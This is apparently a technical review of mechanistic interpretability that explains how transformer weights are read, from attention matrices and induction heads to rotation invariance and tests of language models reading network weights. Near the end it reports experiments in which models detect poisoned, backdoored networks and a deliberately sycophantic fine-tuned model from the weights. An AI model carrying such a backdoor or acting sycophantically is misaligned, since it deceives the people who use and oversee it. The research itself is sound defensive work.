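# Reading the weights of large transformers: low-rank approximation, chosen directions and sparse decomposition

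## What a transformer's weights are and what it means to read them

A transformer is a type of neural network, and almost every large language model in use today is one. It takes in text and computes a probability for each possible next piece of text. Its weights, or parameters, are the numbers it uses in this computation, and they are arranged in matrices. Training adjusts the weights, of which a large model has billions, and afterwards they stay the same whatever text comes in. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to reverse-engineer the procedure encoded in a network's trained weights. Much of the field starts from what happens inside a model while it runs on particular texts, whereas reading the weights means starting from the matrices themselves. Researchers have read a good part of some very small transformers this way. Large ones are harder to read, partly because of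 their size and partly because of superposition, the storage of more functions than there are dimensions. Most methods for reading large models therefore look for directions along which the matrices can be interpreted.

### From token to prediction

A tokeniser first splits the text into tokens, which are whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and researchers still use because they can analyse it on modest hardware, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Its embedding matrix holds one vector of 768 numbers for each token. At each position in the text, the model looks up the token's vector and adds a second vector that marks the position.

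The sum is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector at each position that every layer reads from and adds to. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treat the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. At any depth, it is the embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. A layer's output stays in the stream unless a later layer writes its negative, so a late layer can read an early layer's output directly. The product of the early layer's output matrix and the late layer's input matrix, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual weight, gives the strength of this connection.

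GPT-2 small has twelve blocks, each with an attention layer followed by an MLP layer. Only attention moves information between positions. Each attention layer has twelve heads, which copy information from the streams of earlier tokens into the stream of the current one. Textbooks usually describe the layer as stacking the heads' results and multiplying the stack by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to multiplying each head's result by its own slice of the matrix and adding the twelve products, so a researcher can study one head without the other eleven.

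The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by an input matrix to get 3,072 numbers, one for each neuron, and applies a function called GeLU to each number. GeLU's output is close to zero for strongly negative inputs and close to the input itself for large positive ones. A second matrix converts the result back to 768 numbers, which the layer adds to the stream. A neuron's incoming weights show what pushes it up or down, and its outgoing weights show what it adds to the stream when active. But because GeLU is nonlinear, the two matrices cannot be multiplied into a single matrix that describes the layer. This is a serious obstacle to reading the weights, since MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

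Before each layer reads the stream, a normalisation step subtracts the average of the vector's entries, divides by their spread, then rescales and shifts the result by learned amounts. Everything except the division is fixed, so a researcher can fold it into the neighbouring matrix. The division multiplies the whole vector by a positive number that varies with the input, which changes the signal's strength but not its direction. This makes it hard to compare the strengths of two connections that pass through different layers' normalisation steps.

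After the last block, the unembedding matrix turns the residual stream into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities.

### Directions, bases and rank

A direction is a vector of length one, such as (0.6, 0.8). The dot product of two vectors multiplies their matching entries and adds the results. When one of the vectors is a direction, the dot product measures how much of the other lies along it. For example, the vector (3, 4) has length 5, and (3, 4) · (0.6, 0.8) = 1.8 + 3.2 = 5, so all of it lies along this direction. The vector (4, −3) is at a right angle to the same direction, so the dot product is 0.

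A basis is a choice of axes, and changing it changes a vector's coordinates but not the vector itself. For example, the vector with coordinates (3, 4) on the standard axes has coordinates (5, 0) when the axes are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6).

A matrix acts on vectors as a linear map. The matrix with rows (2, 0) and (1, 1) sends (1, 0) to (2, 1) and (0, 1) to (0, 1). Because the map is linear, these two results determine its output for every other input. For example, it sends (3, 4) to three times the first result plus four times the second, which is (6, 7). The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in which its output can vary, which is two for this matrix. The matrix with rows (0.6, 0.8) and (1.2, 1.6) has rank one, because every output is a multiple of (1, 2). It multiplies (1, 2) by the input's component along (0.6, 0.8), so it sends (3, 4) to (5, 10) and (4, −3) to (0,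 0).

People who read weights hope to find a sentence like that for real matrices, with a meaning attached to each direction. The meaning usually comes from a feature. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah (2022) gives an easy definition of a feature as a property of the input that the network encodes as a direction in activation space, but admits that a satisfying definition is surprisingly hard to find.

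A model's coordinate axes need not line up with features. Suppose someone rotates the residual stream, and rotates every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match. Once the fixed parts of normalisation are folded into the weights, the model's predictions stay exactly the same, even though every entry in those matrices changes. Elhage and colleagues say that the stream has no privileged basis, meaning that no single coordinate has a particular reason to stand for anything. MLP neurons are different because GeLU acts on each of them separately, so a rotation would change the result. That gives features some reason to line up with single neurons, though often they don't.

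### The two matrices of an attention head

Each head has four weight matrices. In GPT-2 small W_Q, W_K and W_V have 64 rows and 768 columns, and they turn the stream into a query, a key and a value of 64 numbers each. W_O has 768 rows and 64 columns and leads back to the stream. The query at the current position i and the key at an earlier position j decide how strongly the head attends from i to j. The score is their dot product:

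(W_Q x_i) · (W_K x_j) = x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j = x_iᵀ W_QK x_j, with W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K.

The head divides the scores by 8, the square root of 64, and softmax turns them into attention weights A_ij that are positive and sum to one over the current and earlier positions. The head then adds this to the stream at position i:

Σ_j A_ij W_O W_V x_j = Σ_j A_ij W_OV x_j, with W_OV = W_O W_V.

An attention head can be described by two matrices, without separate queries, keys and values. The QK matrix determines where the head attends, and the OV matrix determines what it writes when it attends there. If a researcher records the attention weights on some text and holds them fixed, the head becomes a linear map, which is why attention has proved much easier to read than the MLP layers.

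Another reason to work with the products is that the separate matrices aren't unique. If we multiply W_V by any invertible 64-by-64 matrix and W_O by its inverse on the other side, W_OV doesn't change and the head behaves exactly as before. The 64 coordinates of a value vector are therefore as arbitrary as those of the stream. The same is true of queries and keys in GPT-2. Many newer models, however, rotate queries and keys by an amount that depends on position, so a head has in effect a different QK matrix for each distance between tokens.

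The products W_OV and W_QK are both 768 × 768 matrices, but each has rank at most 64. W_V reduces its input to 64 numbers and W_O cannot add independent directions, so the rank of W_OV cannot exceed 64. The same argument applies to W_QK. W_V and W_O together hold 98,304 numbers, a sixth of the 589,824 entries in W_OV. W_OV maps at least 704 independent directions in the 768-dimensional stream to zero. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, count the low rank as a practical advantage because it narrows the search for the subspaces through which one head passes information to another.

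### Weights and activations

An activation is a number that the model computes as it processes a particular text, such as an entry of the stream, the output of a neuron or an attention weight (which, despite its name, is not a weight in the sense used here). A neuron's value on a sentence about Paris, for example, applies only to that sentence. Weights exist before the model receives any text. Olah compares them to a compiled program, and activations to the computer's memory while the program runs. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes weights as the natural global components of a network, since they give the direct effect of one unit on another in every context where the two appear.

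Reading the weights is attractive because they are a finite description of what the model does on every input, just as two facts settled the linear map above for every vector in the plane. A test set can cover only a tiny fraction of inputs, since a vocabulary of 50,000 gives about 10^94 possible texts of twenty tokens. In principle, then, a reader of weights can find rare behaviour without having the input that triggers it. In practice, the behaviour may be scattered over a great many entries, which makes it hard to recognise.

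Weights are also what an engineer has to change to repair a model. Some methods fit simple substitute functions to the activations on either side of a layer. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) argues that these functions have a different form from the network, so findings from them are hard to turn into precise parameter edits with predictable effects.

A weight describes a direct effect, but what the model does also depends on everything else that is active at the time. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, distinguish explaining one specific example from reasoning about the model as a whole, and the two can lead to different conclusions. *Circuit Insights* (2025) compares them for the prompt "The team completed all". Some strong connections appeared both in the circuit traced on that prompt and in the weights, but the circuit also contained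 connections that depended on the preceding words. For one feature in layer 20, the tokens with the largest weights were "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", which had essentially nothing to do with how the feature behaves.

A single entry of a weight matrix means almost nothing on its own. Suppose the entry in row 12 and column 305 of some OV matrix is 0.03. If coordinate 305 rises by one at a position that has the head's full attention, coordinate 12 rises by 0.03 at the current position. The 0.03 has no meaning because neither coordinate stands for anything. Olah makes the same point with the line of code `y = x + 5`, which is meaningless to a reader who doesn't know what x and y are.

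In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) showed how to interpret weights in an image-recognition network. For a neuron that responds to cars, they took the incoming weights at each position in its field of view and generated a picture of what those weights respond to. The pictures showed windows in the upper part and wheels below. The weights were readable because both their inputs (parts of a car) and their output (a car) had been identified. In a language model, the inputs and outputs can be features, or they can be tokens if someone multiplies the matrices out to the vocabulary, which gives an expanded matrix. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a copying head in terms of features. Its OV matrix maps the direction for a property X to the direction that makes the model say X. The OV matrix of a head that looks one token back maps X to "the previous token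 was X".

### When a reading counts as successful

People can easily find a plausible explanation for a list of large weights, so a reading is more credible if it also predicts what changes when the weight or direction is removed from the model. Researchers call this removal ablation. They usually set the weight, or the component along the direction, to zero and run the model again.

Merullo and colleagues tested a reading of GPT-2 small's weights by editing them. In the text "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", the sensible next word is "Mary". Earlier work had found four heads that reduce a later head's attention to the repeated name. Merullo and colleagues split each of these heads' matrices into 64 rank-one pieces by singular value decomposition (SVD), and used the weights to find the piece with the strongest connection to the later head. Then they zeroed that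 piece and measured the later head's attention to "Mary" minus its attention to the first "John". The difference generally fell by 7 to 14 percent, though for one of the four heads the removal had little effect. Each edit removed only one piece of one head and left the other three heads unchanged.

A removal can also test whether a description picks out the right occasions. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, had a language model write a short rule for when a given weight matters, for instance "the current token is a number". They removed the weight everywhere, then put it back only where the rule applies, and measured cross-entropy, the standard loss for next-token prediction (lower is better). Writing CE_0 for the loss of the intact model, CE_∅ for the loss with the weight gone and CE_f for the loss with the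 weight restored where rule f holds, they define

recovery = 1 − (CE_f − CE_0) / (CE_∅ − CE_0).

The inverse is calculated the same way as recovery, but with the weight restored only where the rule does not hold. If removing a weight raises the loss by 0.010, restoring it only where the rule holds lowers the loss by 0.009, and restoring it only where the rule does not hold lowers the loss by 0.002, then recovery is 0.9 and the inverse is 0.2. A rule passes if recovery is at least 0.75, the inverse is at most 0.25, and the rule applies to no more than half of all positions. Without the last condition, a rule that applied everywhere would pass with a recovery of 1 and an inverse of 0.

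In Pythia-70m, a small language model with ordinary training, far fewer weights passed on new text. On the text from which the rules came, 12.0 percent of the sampled MLP weights passed. On one new sample 5.0 percent passed, and only 0.4 percent passed reliably across ten new samples. This fits the argument that single entries of an ordinary weight matrix have no meaning of their own, but it doesn't prove it. None of the sampled weights had a large effect on the loss, and a rule for a weight with little effect is hard to confirm.

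We can know what a weight does without knowing whether it improves the model. Turner and colleagues therefore measure both how much a weight changes the predictions and whether removing it raises or lowers the loss on average. They call the second measure helpfulness, and they find that some weights are harmful.

A failed removal test is harder to interpret than a passed one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that the outcome depends on more than the accuracy of the reading, and gives the example of the hydra effect, in which other components may make up for a missing one. The predicted change may then not happen even if the reading of an important head is correct. Redundancy can also make the weights misleading. Elhage and colleagues observe that a head may have a weight of zero for some token only because another head already does that job.

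A description may pass a test by reproducing the model's output, yet compute that output differently from the model. Researchers call a description faithful only if it matches the model's computation as well as its output. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of the field, reports that there are no accepted metrics for faithfulness or completeness. Each group sets its own threshold, so success rates from different papers can rarely be compared.

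## Reading a small model token by token

Elhage and colleagues showed that a researcher can read a small enough transformer directly from its matrices, as connections between tokens. They trained models with zero, one and two layers, and left out the MLP layers, which are not linear. Most of the models have twelve heads per layer and a stream of 768 numbers, like GPT-2 small. Unlike GPT-2, they add position information only when a head computes its queries and keys, so the stream entering the first layer holds only the token's embedding.

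### One layer as a sum of paths

A model with no layers multiplies the current token's embedding by the unembedding matrix, so its logits come from the single matrix W_U W_E. Since it has no access to earlier tokens, it can at best learn how often each token follows the current one, for example that "Obama" often follows "Barack".

Now add one attention layer. Let t_i be a vector with a 1 in the row of the token at position i and zeros elsewhere, so that the token's embedding is W_E t_i. Head h adds Σ_j A^h_ij W^h_OV W_E t_j to the stream. The unembedding is linear, so we can apply it to each part of the stream separately and add the results:

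logits_i = W_U W_E t_i + Σ_h Σ_j A^h_ij (W_U W^h_OV W_E) t_j.

The first term is the direct path from the current token to the prediction, the same matrix as in the model with no layers. Each head contributes one more term. Its attention weights A^h_ij come from the scores

t_iᵀ (W_Eᵀ W^h_QK W_E) t_j,

plus whatever the positions contribute.

The matrices in brackets are the head's two expanded matrices. Each has one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary, and its entries have a meaning, unlike those of a raw OV matrix. In the expanded OV matrix, the entry in row c and column a is how much the logit of token c rises when the head attends only to token a. In the expanded QK matrix, the entry in row b and column a is the score that token a receives when b is the current token.

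### Skip-trigrams

We can read a head by choosing an earlier token a and looking at its column in both matrices. The largest entries in the QK column belong to the current tokens from which the head attends to a. The largest entries in the OV column belong to the next tokens that the head makes more likely when it does. Together they give patterns of the form "a … b c", where a occurs somewhere earlier, b is the current token and c is the predicted one. Elhage and colleagues call these patterns skip-trigrams.

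One example depends on how tokenisers treat spaces. "Ralph" is usually a single token that includes the space before it, but after an opening quotation mark there is no space, so the tokeniser splits the name into "R" and "alph". Some heads attend from "R" back to an earlier " Ralph" and raise the logit of "alph". Another skip-trigram, "Israel … K nes", contains the start of "Knesset", the name of Israel's parliament. Most of the large entries are simpler and describe copying, where a token raises its own logit and the QK matrix limits this to places where the token could plausibly come next. A few heads attend mainly by position, for example to the current or previous token, and the expanded QK matrix shows little of what they do.

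Scores in different rows of the QK matrix can't be compared directly. Each row holds one current token's scores for earlier tokens, and softmax compares scores only within a row, so adding 5 to every entry in a row wouldn't change the attention. If the row for "in" has a score of 8 and the row for "at" has a score of 6, we therefore can't tell which token attends more strongly. Elhage and colleagues found no clearly right way to put the rows on a common scale.

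Reading the two matrices together also explains a kind of mistake that would be baffling from the outside. Suppose a head has learned both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". It gives "keep" an attention weight of 0.5 when the current token is "in" and 0.4 when it is "at". Attending fully to "keep" raises the logit of "mind" by 4 and that of "bay" by 5. The head then adds these amounts (the numbers are invented for illustration):

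| Text so far | "mind" | "bay" |
|---|---|---|
| keep … in | 0.5 × 4 = 2.0 | 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 |
| keep … at | 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 | 0.4 × 5 = 2.0 |

The head has also raised "at mind" and "in bay", and it has raised "in bay" the most. Choosing other numbers wouldn't fix this, because each entry is an attention weight times an OV entry. The product of the two right entries therefore always equals the product of the two wrong ones (here 4.0), and a head cannot raise the right pair while leaving the wrong pair at zero. The head's output has the form f₁(a, b) × f₂(a, c), with no factor that depends on b and c together. The rest of the model can offset the error, for instance if the direct path lowers "bay" after "in", or if a second head handles one of the phrases. Elhage and colleagues found many such errors in the expanded weights, though they admit to displaying the more interesting ones, and they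 didn't measure how much the errors increase the model's loss. They think the model probably still benefits overall.

### Testing a head for copying

An expanded matrix has too many entries to read one by one, so Elhage and colleagues wanted a single number that would show whether a head copies, and they based it on eigenvalues. A vector v is an eigenvector of a matrix M if Mv = λv, where the number λ is its eigenvalue. When M is an expanded OV matrix and λ is positive, v describes a weighted set of tokens that raises the logits of that same set. For example, v might give plural words positive weights and singular words negative ones, so that each group raises its own logits and lowers the other's. A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, and many complex ones. In their one-layer model, 10 of the 12 heads had mostly positive eigenvalues, which agreed with what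 they saw when they inspected entries directly.

The calculation takes little compute, even though W_U W_O W_V W_E has about 50,000 rows and columns. The products AB and BA have the same non-zero eigenvalues, so a researcher can use W_V W_E W_U W_O instead, which has only 64 rows and columns.

An OV matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still fail to copy some tokens. For example, with a vocabulary of two tokens, the OV matrix with rows (4, −3) and (2, −1) has eigenvalues 1 and 2, with eigenvectors (1, 1) and (3, 2). Its second diagonal entry is −1, so attending to the second token lowers that token's own logit. This can happen because the eigenvectors are not at right angles. The eigenvalues always add up to the sum of the diagonal entries (here 3), so a matrix with positive eigenvalues still copies on average.

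A second difficulty is that copying has no sharp boundary. In slightly larger models, Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helps the model choose pronouns and conjugate verbs. Such a head passes on a property of a word without repeating the word. They also considered other measures of copying, such as the diagonal entries and how often a token raises its own logit more than any other. These led to the same conclusion about the heads they studied, but they didn't regard any of the measures as a fully reliable definition.

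### Two layers and induction heads

In a two-layer model, the second layer's heads read a stream that already contains the output of the first layer's heads. A second-layer head can use this output in its query, key or value, and Elhage and colleagues call these uses Q-, K- and V-composition. Q- and K-composition change where the second-layer head attends, while V-composition changes what it moves. In V-composition, the pair of heads acts like one additional head whose OV matrix is the product of their two OV matrices. With twelve heads in each layer, there are 144 such pairs.

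To find the pairs that matter, they measured how far the directions one head writes to overlap with the directions another head reads from. For a first-layer head with matrix W_OV and a second-layer head with matrix W′_QK, the K-composition score is

‖W′_QK W_OV‖_F / (‖W′_QK‖_F ‖W_OV‖_F).

The Frobenius norm ‖ ‖_F is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. For Q-composition, the formula uses the transpose of W′_QK in place of W′_QK, and for V-composition it uses W′_OV. In the simplest case, the first head writes only along (0.6, 0.8). If the second head's keys depend only on that direction, the score is 1. If they depend only on (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to it, the score is 0, and if they depend only on (1, 0), the score is 0.6. In a stream of 768 dimensions, two randomly oriented matrices score about 1/√768, or 0.036, so Elhage and colleagues subtracted the value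 expected for random matrices. Merullo and colleagues later applied this kind of score to single rank-one pieces of a head.

Several second-layer heads had high K-composition with one first-layer head, which attends mainly to the previous token. These second-layer heads are induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the token that followed it will come next.

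Suppose the tokeniser splits "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley", and the name has already appeared once. At the first "urs", the previous-token head has copied information about "D" into the residual stream, so the induction head's key at that position encodes "D". When "D" appears a second time, its query matches this key. The induction head then attends to "urs", and its OV matrix raises the logit of that token. If the current token has not occurred before, the head attends to a special token at the start of the text and has little effect.

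The weights allow a check on this account. If the first-layer head attends fully to the previous token, the induction head's score for position j includes the term

t_iᵀ (W_Eᵀ W′_QK W_OV W_E) t_{j−1},

which compares the current token with the token just before position j. On the proposed account, this matrix should give high scores when the two tokens are the same, and the head's expanded OV matrix should copy. Elhage and colleagues applied the eigenvalue test to both matrices, and all the induction heads came out at the extreme positive end of both. They had already selected these heads for their strong K-composition, which might seem to make the test circular. But the composition score measures only size, and a large product could just as well have had negative eigenvalues.

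They also ran the model on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. Knowing which words usually go together doesn't help on such text, but the induction heads still attended to the right places. V-composition mattered much less in this model. When they froze the attention patterns and removed every path through two heads' OV matrices in succession, the loss changed little.

The published figure of composition scores was wrong because the software reordered long matrix products to save time, and the authors later replaced it. Reordering a product in a cycle leaves its eigenvalues the same, as in the 64-by-64 shortcut, but it can change the Frobenius norm. For example, let A have rows (0, 1) and (0, 0), and let B have rows (1, 0) and (0, 0). AB is zero, but BA has a norm of 1. The faulty scores happened to pick out the connection between previous-token heads and induction heads and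 to hide others. The corrected figure still shows that connection, but it also shows that the model has more composition than the original article described, because two of the induction heads also depend on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

### How far this counts as understanding

A single expanded OV matrix has about 2.5 billion entries. The one-layer model has two expanded matrices for each of its twelve heads, or about 60 billion entries in total, although its attention layer has only about 2.4 million parameters. Each entry has a meaning and no algorithm remains hidden, but nobody could hold all the entries in their head. Elhage and colleagues conclude that they understand the model only as someone understands a giant linear regression from its weights, or a large database from knowing how to query it.

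They hoped that some form of matrix decomposition or dimensionality reduction would summarise the expanded matrices, but did not claim to know which. There is some reason to hope so, because each matrix has low rank and is therefore determined by far fewer than 2.5 billion numbers. Their method also left out the MLP layers, and Turner and colleagues did not publish their reading of a one-layer model with an MLP layer until 2026.

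### Language models as readers of weights

If a network has too many weights for a person to read, a language model might read them instead. In 2026 Takehi and colleagues at MIT gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the weights of small neural networks as text. They reported that it could describe what the networks did, repair them and write new ones. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, points out that most of their tests used one to four attempts, with no controls and no stated grading rules. Several researchers repeated and extended the tests in November 2026.

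Kundu's test on transformers comes closest to the work on induction heads. He trained three character-level models of about 7 million parameters on Python code, romanised Japanese and English, and removed the embedding and unembedding matrices. He gave the remaining matrices to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in a Python session, where it could calculate with them but not run the model. He asked which heads copy and which language the model had learned, without suggesting a method. In all 15 runs, Claude multiplied out the QK and OV matrices, computed composition scores against random matrices, and named the induction head. Every head it named had a higher measured induction score than every head it left out, though on two of the models it usually named too many. It never found the strongest previous-token head in the Python model, because it concluded that such heads must be in the first layer.

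Claude answered "English" to the question about language in all 15 runs, so its five correct answers don't show that it could identify the language. Its own analysis found that the Python model used about 75 to 100 directions for its characters, while the other two models used 26 to 38. This difference was a useful clue, but Claude took every one of these figures as a sign of English.

Claude did better on a larger model when it could use the vocabulary. Kundu fine-tuned three pairs of copies of Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model, so that one model in each pair answered correctly and the other was sycophantic, repeating whatever answer the user suggested. From the weights alone, Claude picked the sycophantic model in 6 of 6 runs. It multiplied each head's OV matrix out to the vocabulary and found that late heads in one of the two models copied answer labels such as "A" and "B" far more strongly.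 The expanded OV matrix therefore worked in an 18-layer model, on a question narrow enough to need only a few of its entries. The evidence is weaker than six successes suggest, because both runs on each pair named the same head and half of the training data used exactly these labels. Kundu also didn't remove the heads to confirm what they do.

Most of the other tests used small networks that play games or classify images. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) found that Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each named the right game in all 12 attempts. Both models did no better than chance when the numbers within each matrix were shuffled, so they had been getting the answer from the weights. But much of the information came from the first layer, where the weights form a map of the board that a person can also see in a simple heatmap. On three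 new games the team designed, Astra worked out where things were on the board but mostly missed the rules, such as what each action does.

Other controls show how much a model's answers depend on its priors. Kundu padded four small control networks to a common shape so that their sizes would not identify them. He accidentally chose the shape of LunarLander, a well-known benchmark, and Claude answered "LunarLander" in 26 of 28 attempts. However, it correctly identified all ten untrained networks in his tests.

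In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) renumbered the outputs of an image classifier to separate what Claude read in the weights from what it expected to find. The network sorts pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard set of vehicles and animals, and Claude had its roughly 125,000 weights as text and no tools. Claude found the split between vehicles and animals at its new position in the output layer. But it then named the classes in their usual order, and all nine pairs it interpreted were wrong. In another run, Claude mistook a satellite-image classifier with 99.57 percent accuracy for a classifier of animal photographs, and labelled the output for trees "frog". Ahmed ran most of his tests once, and following 125,000 weights by hand may be too much for any reader, so the errors don't show that a model with tools would fail the same way.

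A successful edit is limited evidence that the editor could read the network's weights. Kundu gave Claude a network that was supposed to drive a car out of a valley by rocking it back and forth, but it always pushed right and the car never got out. Claude made five edits, each in a single reply without testing, and all of them raised the success rate from zero to at least 99.9 percent. Every edit installed the textbook solution, which is to push in the direction the car is already moving, and four of the five disconnected the trained units altogether.

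Kundu also repeated the most striking of the original results, an edit to Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model from Alibaba. When this model reasons through a maths problem, it usually repeats itself until it runs out of tokens. Claude could test its edits on practice problems and see summaries of the activations, so it wasn't relying on the weights alone. Its best edit changed 6,144 weights and raised the score on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, from 6.7 to 58.1 percent. All the changes acted on the model's output, making its choice of tokens more random, "Wait" less likely and the end of the reasoning more likely. The added randomness alone raised the score to 20.9 percent. Claude found no edit that helped the Gemma model, which rarely gets stuck this way. The Qwen edit seems to have helped by reducing the repetition, without adding any mathematical ability.

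*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested language models on 42 tasks of reading, fixing, writing and compressing networks. The strongest models could read small networks and write game-playing ones without running them, but could not yet patch language models or tell an impossible edit from a hard one. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.535 out of 1 across all tasks.

Networks that language models write are much easier to read. Goworek and colleagues asked Claude and Astra to translate a network that Astra had written for the game Breakout into Python. Both translations chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. But only 815 of the network's 20,486 weights are non-zero, and its units act as on/off switches, whereas ordinary training makes nearly every weight non-zero. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) describes such networks as "programs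 in network form", and reports that a single step of ordinary training destroyed most of one network's success. An exact translation of such a network is therefore weak evidence that a model could translate a trained one.

Goworek and colleagues also tested whether Astra could find a harmful behaviour without knowing what triggers it, which is the most important use for safety. Astra read the weights as text and ran no code. It picked out a small language model with poisoned training data in 10 of 10 runs, and one poisoned by later training in 7 of 10. It never found the trigger in either model or described what the poisoned model would do.

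## Why the same reading fails in a large model

The token-by-token reading worked because only a few matrices lay between a head and the tokens, so a researcher could multiply them together. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers, each with 96 heads and an MLP layer. Anyone reading its weights faces far more matrix entries, a residual stream with arbitrary coordinates, MLP layers that cannot be reduced to a product of matrices, and superposition. The number of entries is probably the least serious of these obstacles, although it is the most obvious.

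### The number of entries

GPT-3 has 96 layers with 96 attention heads each, or 9,216 heads in total. Each head's expanded OV matrix has 2.5 billion entries, so together these matrices have about 2.3 × 10^13. Reading one entry per second without a break would take about 730,000 years, and reading the expanded QK matrices too would double that.

These figures leave out pairs of heads linked by V-composition. GPT-3 has 96 × 95 / 2 = 4,560 pairs of layers and 96 × 96 pairs of heads for each, which makes about 42 million two-head paths, compared with 144 in the two-layer model. It also has about 126 billion three-head paths. Elhage and colleagues point out that the number of two-head paths grows with the square of the number of layers, and the number of three-head paths with the cube. They suspect that V-composition matters more in larger models than in their two-layer one.

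A computer can search every head's expanded OV matrix in GPT-3, though. Each head passes information through only 128 numbers, so computing one entry takes about 128 multiplications. All 2.3 × 10^13 entries take about 3 × 10^15 multiplications, which a single modern AI chip can do in minutes. The program doesn't have to store every entry, since it can keep only the largest. Scoring all 42 million pairs of heads for V-composition takes about 8 × 10^15 multiplications, which is also feasible.

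Checking the entries is much harder than computing them. A large entry may have little effect on the model's predictions. The direct test is to remove the entry and measure the loss on a large amount of text, which nobody can do for all 2.3 × 10^13 entries. Olah and colleagues face the same problem when they connect features instead of tokens, because the number of possible connections grows with the square of the number of features. Ten million features in each of two layers would have 10^14 possible connections between them. They already train dictionaries with tens of millions of features and worry that they will eventually need billions. They propose using estimates that take little compute for most connections and running the direct test on a small sample.

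### Arbitrary coordinates

The residual stream has no privileged basis, and the proof takes only a few lines. Let R be a rotation matrix, so that RᵀR = I, where I is the matrix that leaves every vector unchanged. Replace every matrix W_out that writes to the stream with R W_out, and every matrix W_in that reads from it with W_in Rᵀ. The embedding counts as a writer and the unembedding as a reader. The stream now holds Rx where it used to hold x, and the next layer computes

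(W_in Rᵀ)(R x) = W_in x.

*Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the rotation cancels before the nonlinear function, so GeLU receives the same input as before the rotation. The layer then adds a rotated output to a stream that is already rotated. The same is true of every later layer, and the unembedding undoes the rotation.

The proof requires that rotating a vector before normalisation give the same result as rotating it afterwards. Many newer models use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries. A rotation doesn't change a vector's length, so RMSNorm(Rx) = R RMSNorm(x) and the condition holds. The learned scale for each coordinate would break this equality, so a researcher must first fold the scales into the next matrix. LayerNorm, which GPT-2 and GPT-3 use, also subtracts the average of the entries, so it treats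 the direction in which all entries are equal differently from the others. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) shows how to move the subtraction into the matrices that write to the stream. This produces an RMSNorm model with exactly the same output, which researchers can then rotate freely.

A small example shows what this does to the entries. Suppose an OV matrix has rows (2, 0) and (0, 0). It doubles the first coordinate and deletes the second. A rotation that sends (1, 0) to (0.6, −0.8) turns it into R W_OV Rᵀ, with rows (0.72, −0.96) and (−0.96, 1.28). The head still doubles the component along one direction and deletes everything perpendicular to it, but all four entries are now different from zero and none of them has a meaning of its own. The expanded matrix, by contrast, stays the same:

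(W_U Rᵀ)(R W_OV Rᵀ)(R W_E) = W_U W_OV W_E.

Its rows and columns stand for tokens, and tokens don't depend on the choice of axes.

Engineers use this freedom to compress large models. Ashkboos and colleagues rotate the stream so that its axes follow the directions in which activations vary most, then delete the axes with the least variation. They removed up to 25 percent of Llama-2 70B's parameters and kept 99 percent of its performance on tasks with no examples in the prompt. *QuaRot* (2024) uses the same theorem to run models with 4-bit numbers.

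In trained models, however, some coordinates stand out. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, examined a model with 200 million parameters and a residual stream of 1,280 coordinates. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of these coordinates sometimes took values above 6 or below −6, far outside the usual range. If the axes were arbitrary, a strong feature should be spread over many coordinates. According to *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (2025), such coordinates generally help the model predict frequent tokens, so at least some of them have a readable function.

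The proof still holds, because it concerns what the model computes and not how training arrived at the weights. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah randomly rotated a trained model with a form of RMSNorm, and the loss rose by much less than it differs between training runs. They also trained models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. These models performed as well as the original and had no outliers in the stream. The main suspected cause of the outliers is Adam, the optimiser used in training, because it scales the update to each weight separately. *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* explains that rotating the parameters before training and reversing the rotation afterwards doesn't change the model that plain gradient descent produces, but does change the one that Adam produces. The outliers are worth investigating, but they cover at most about 5 percent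 of the coordinates in the 200-million-parameter model.

MLP neurons look like a better place to start because GeLU gives them a privileged basis. That isn't enough to make them all readable, because many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated properties. In their 2021 work on transformer circuits, Elhage and colleagues had the most success interpreting neurons about 5 percent of the way through a model, which often respond to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings. Elsewhere they found it much harder even to form a hypothesis about what a neuron responded to.

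A layer can have polysemantic neurons without having more features than neurons. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two features whose directions are at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the axes of two neurons, so both neurons respond to both features. A researcher who finds the right rotation can separate the features completely, but the weights of either neuron still describe a mixture.

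### Layers that do not multiply out

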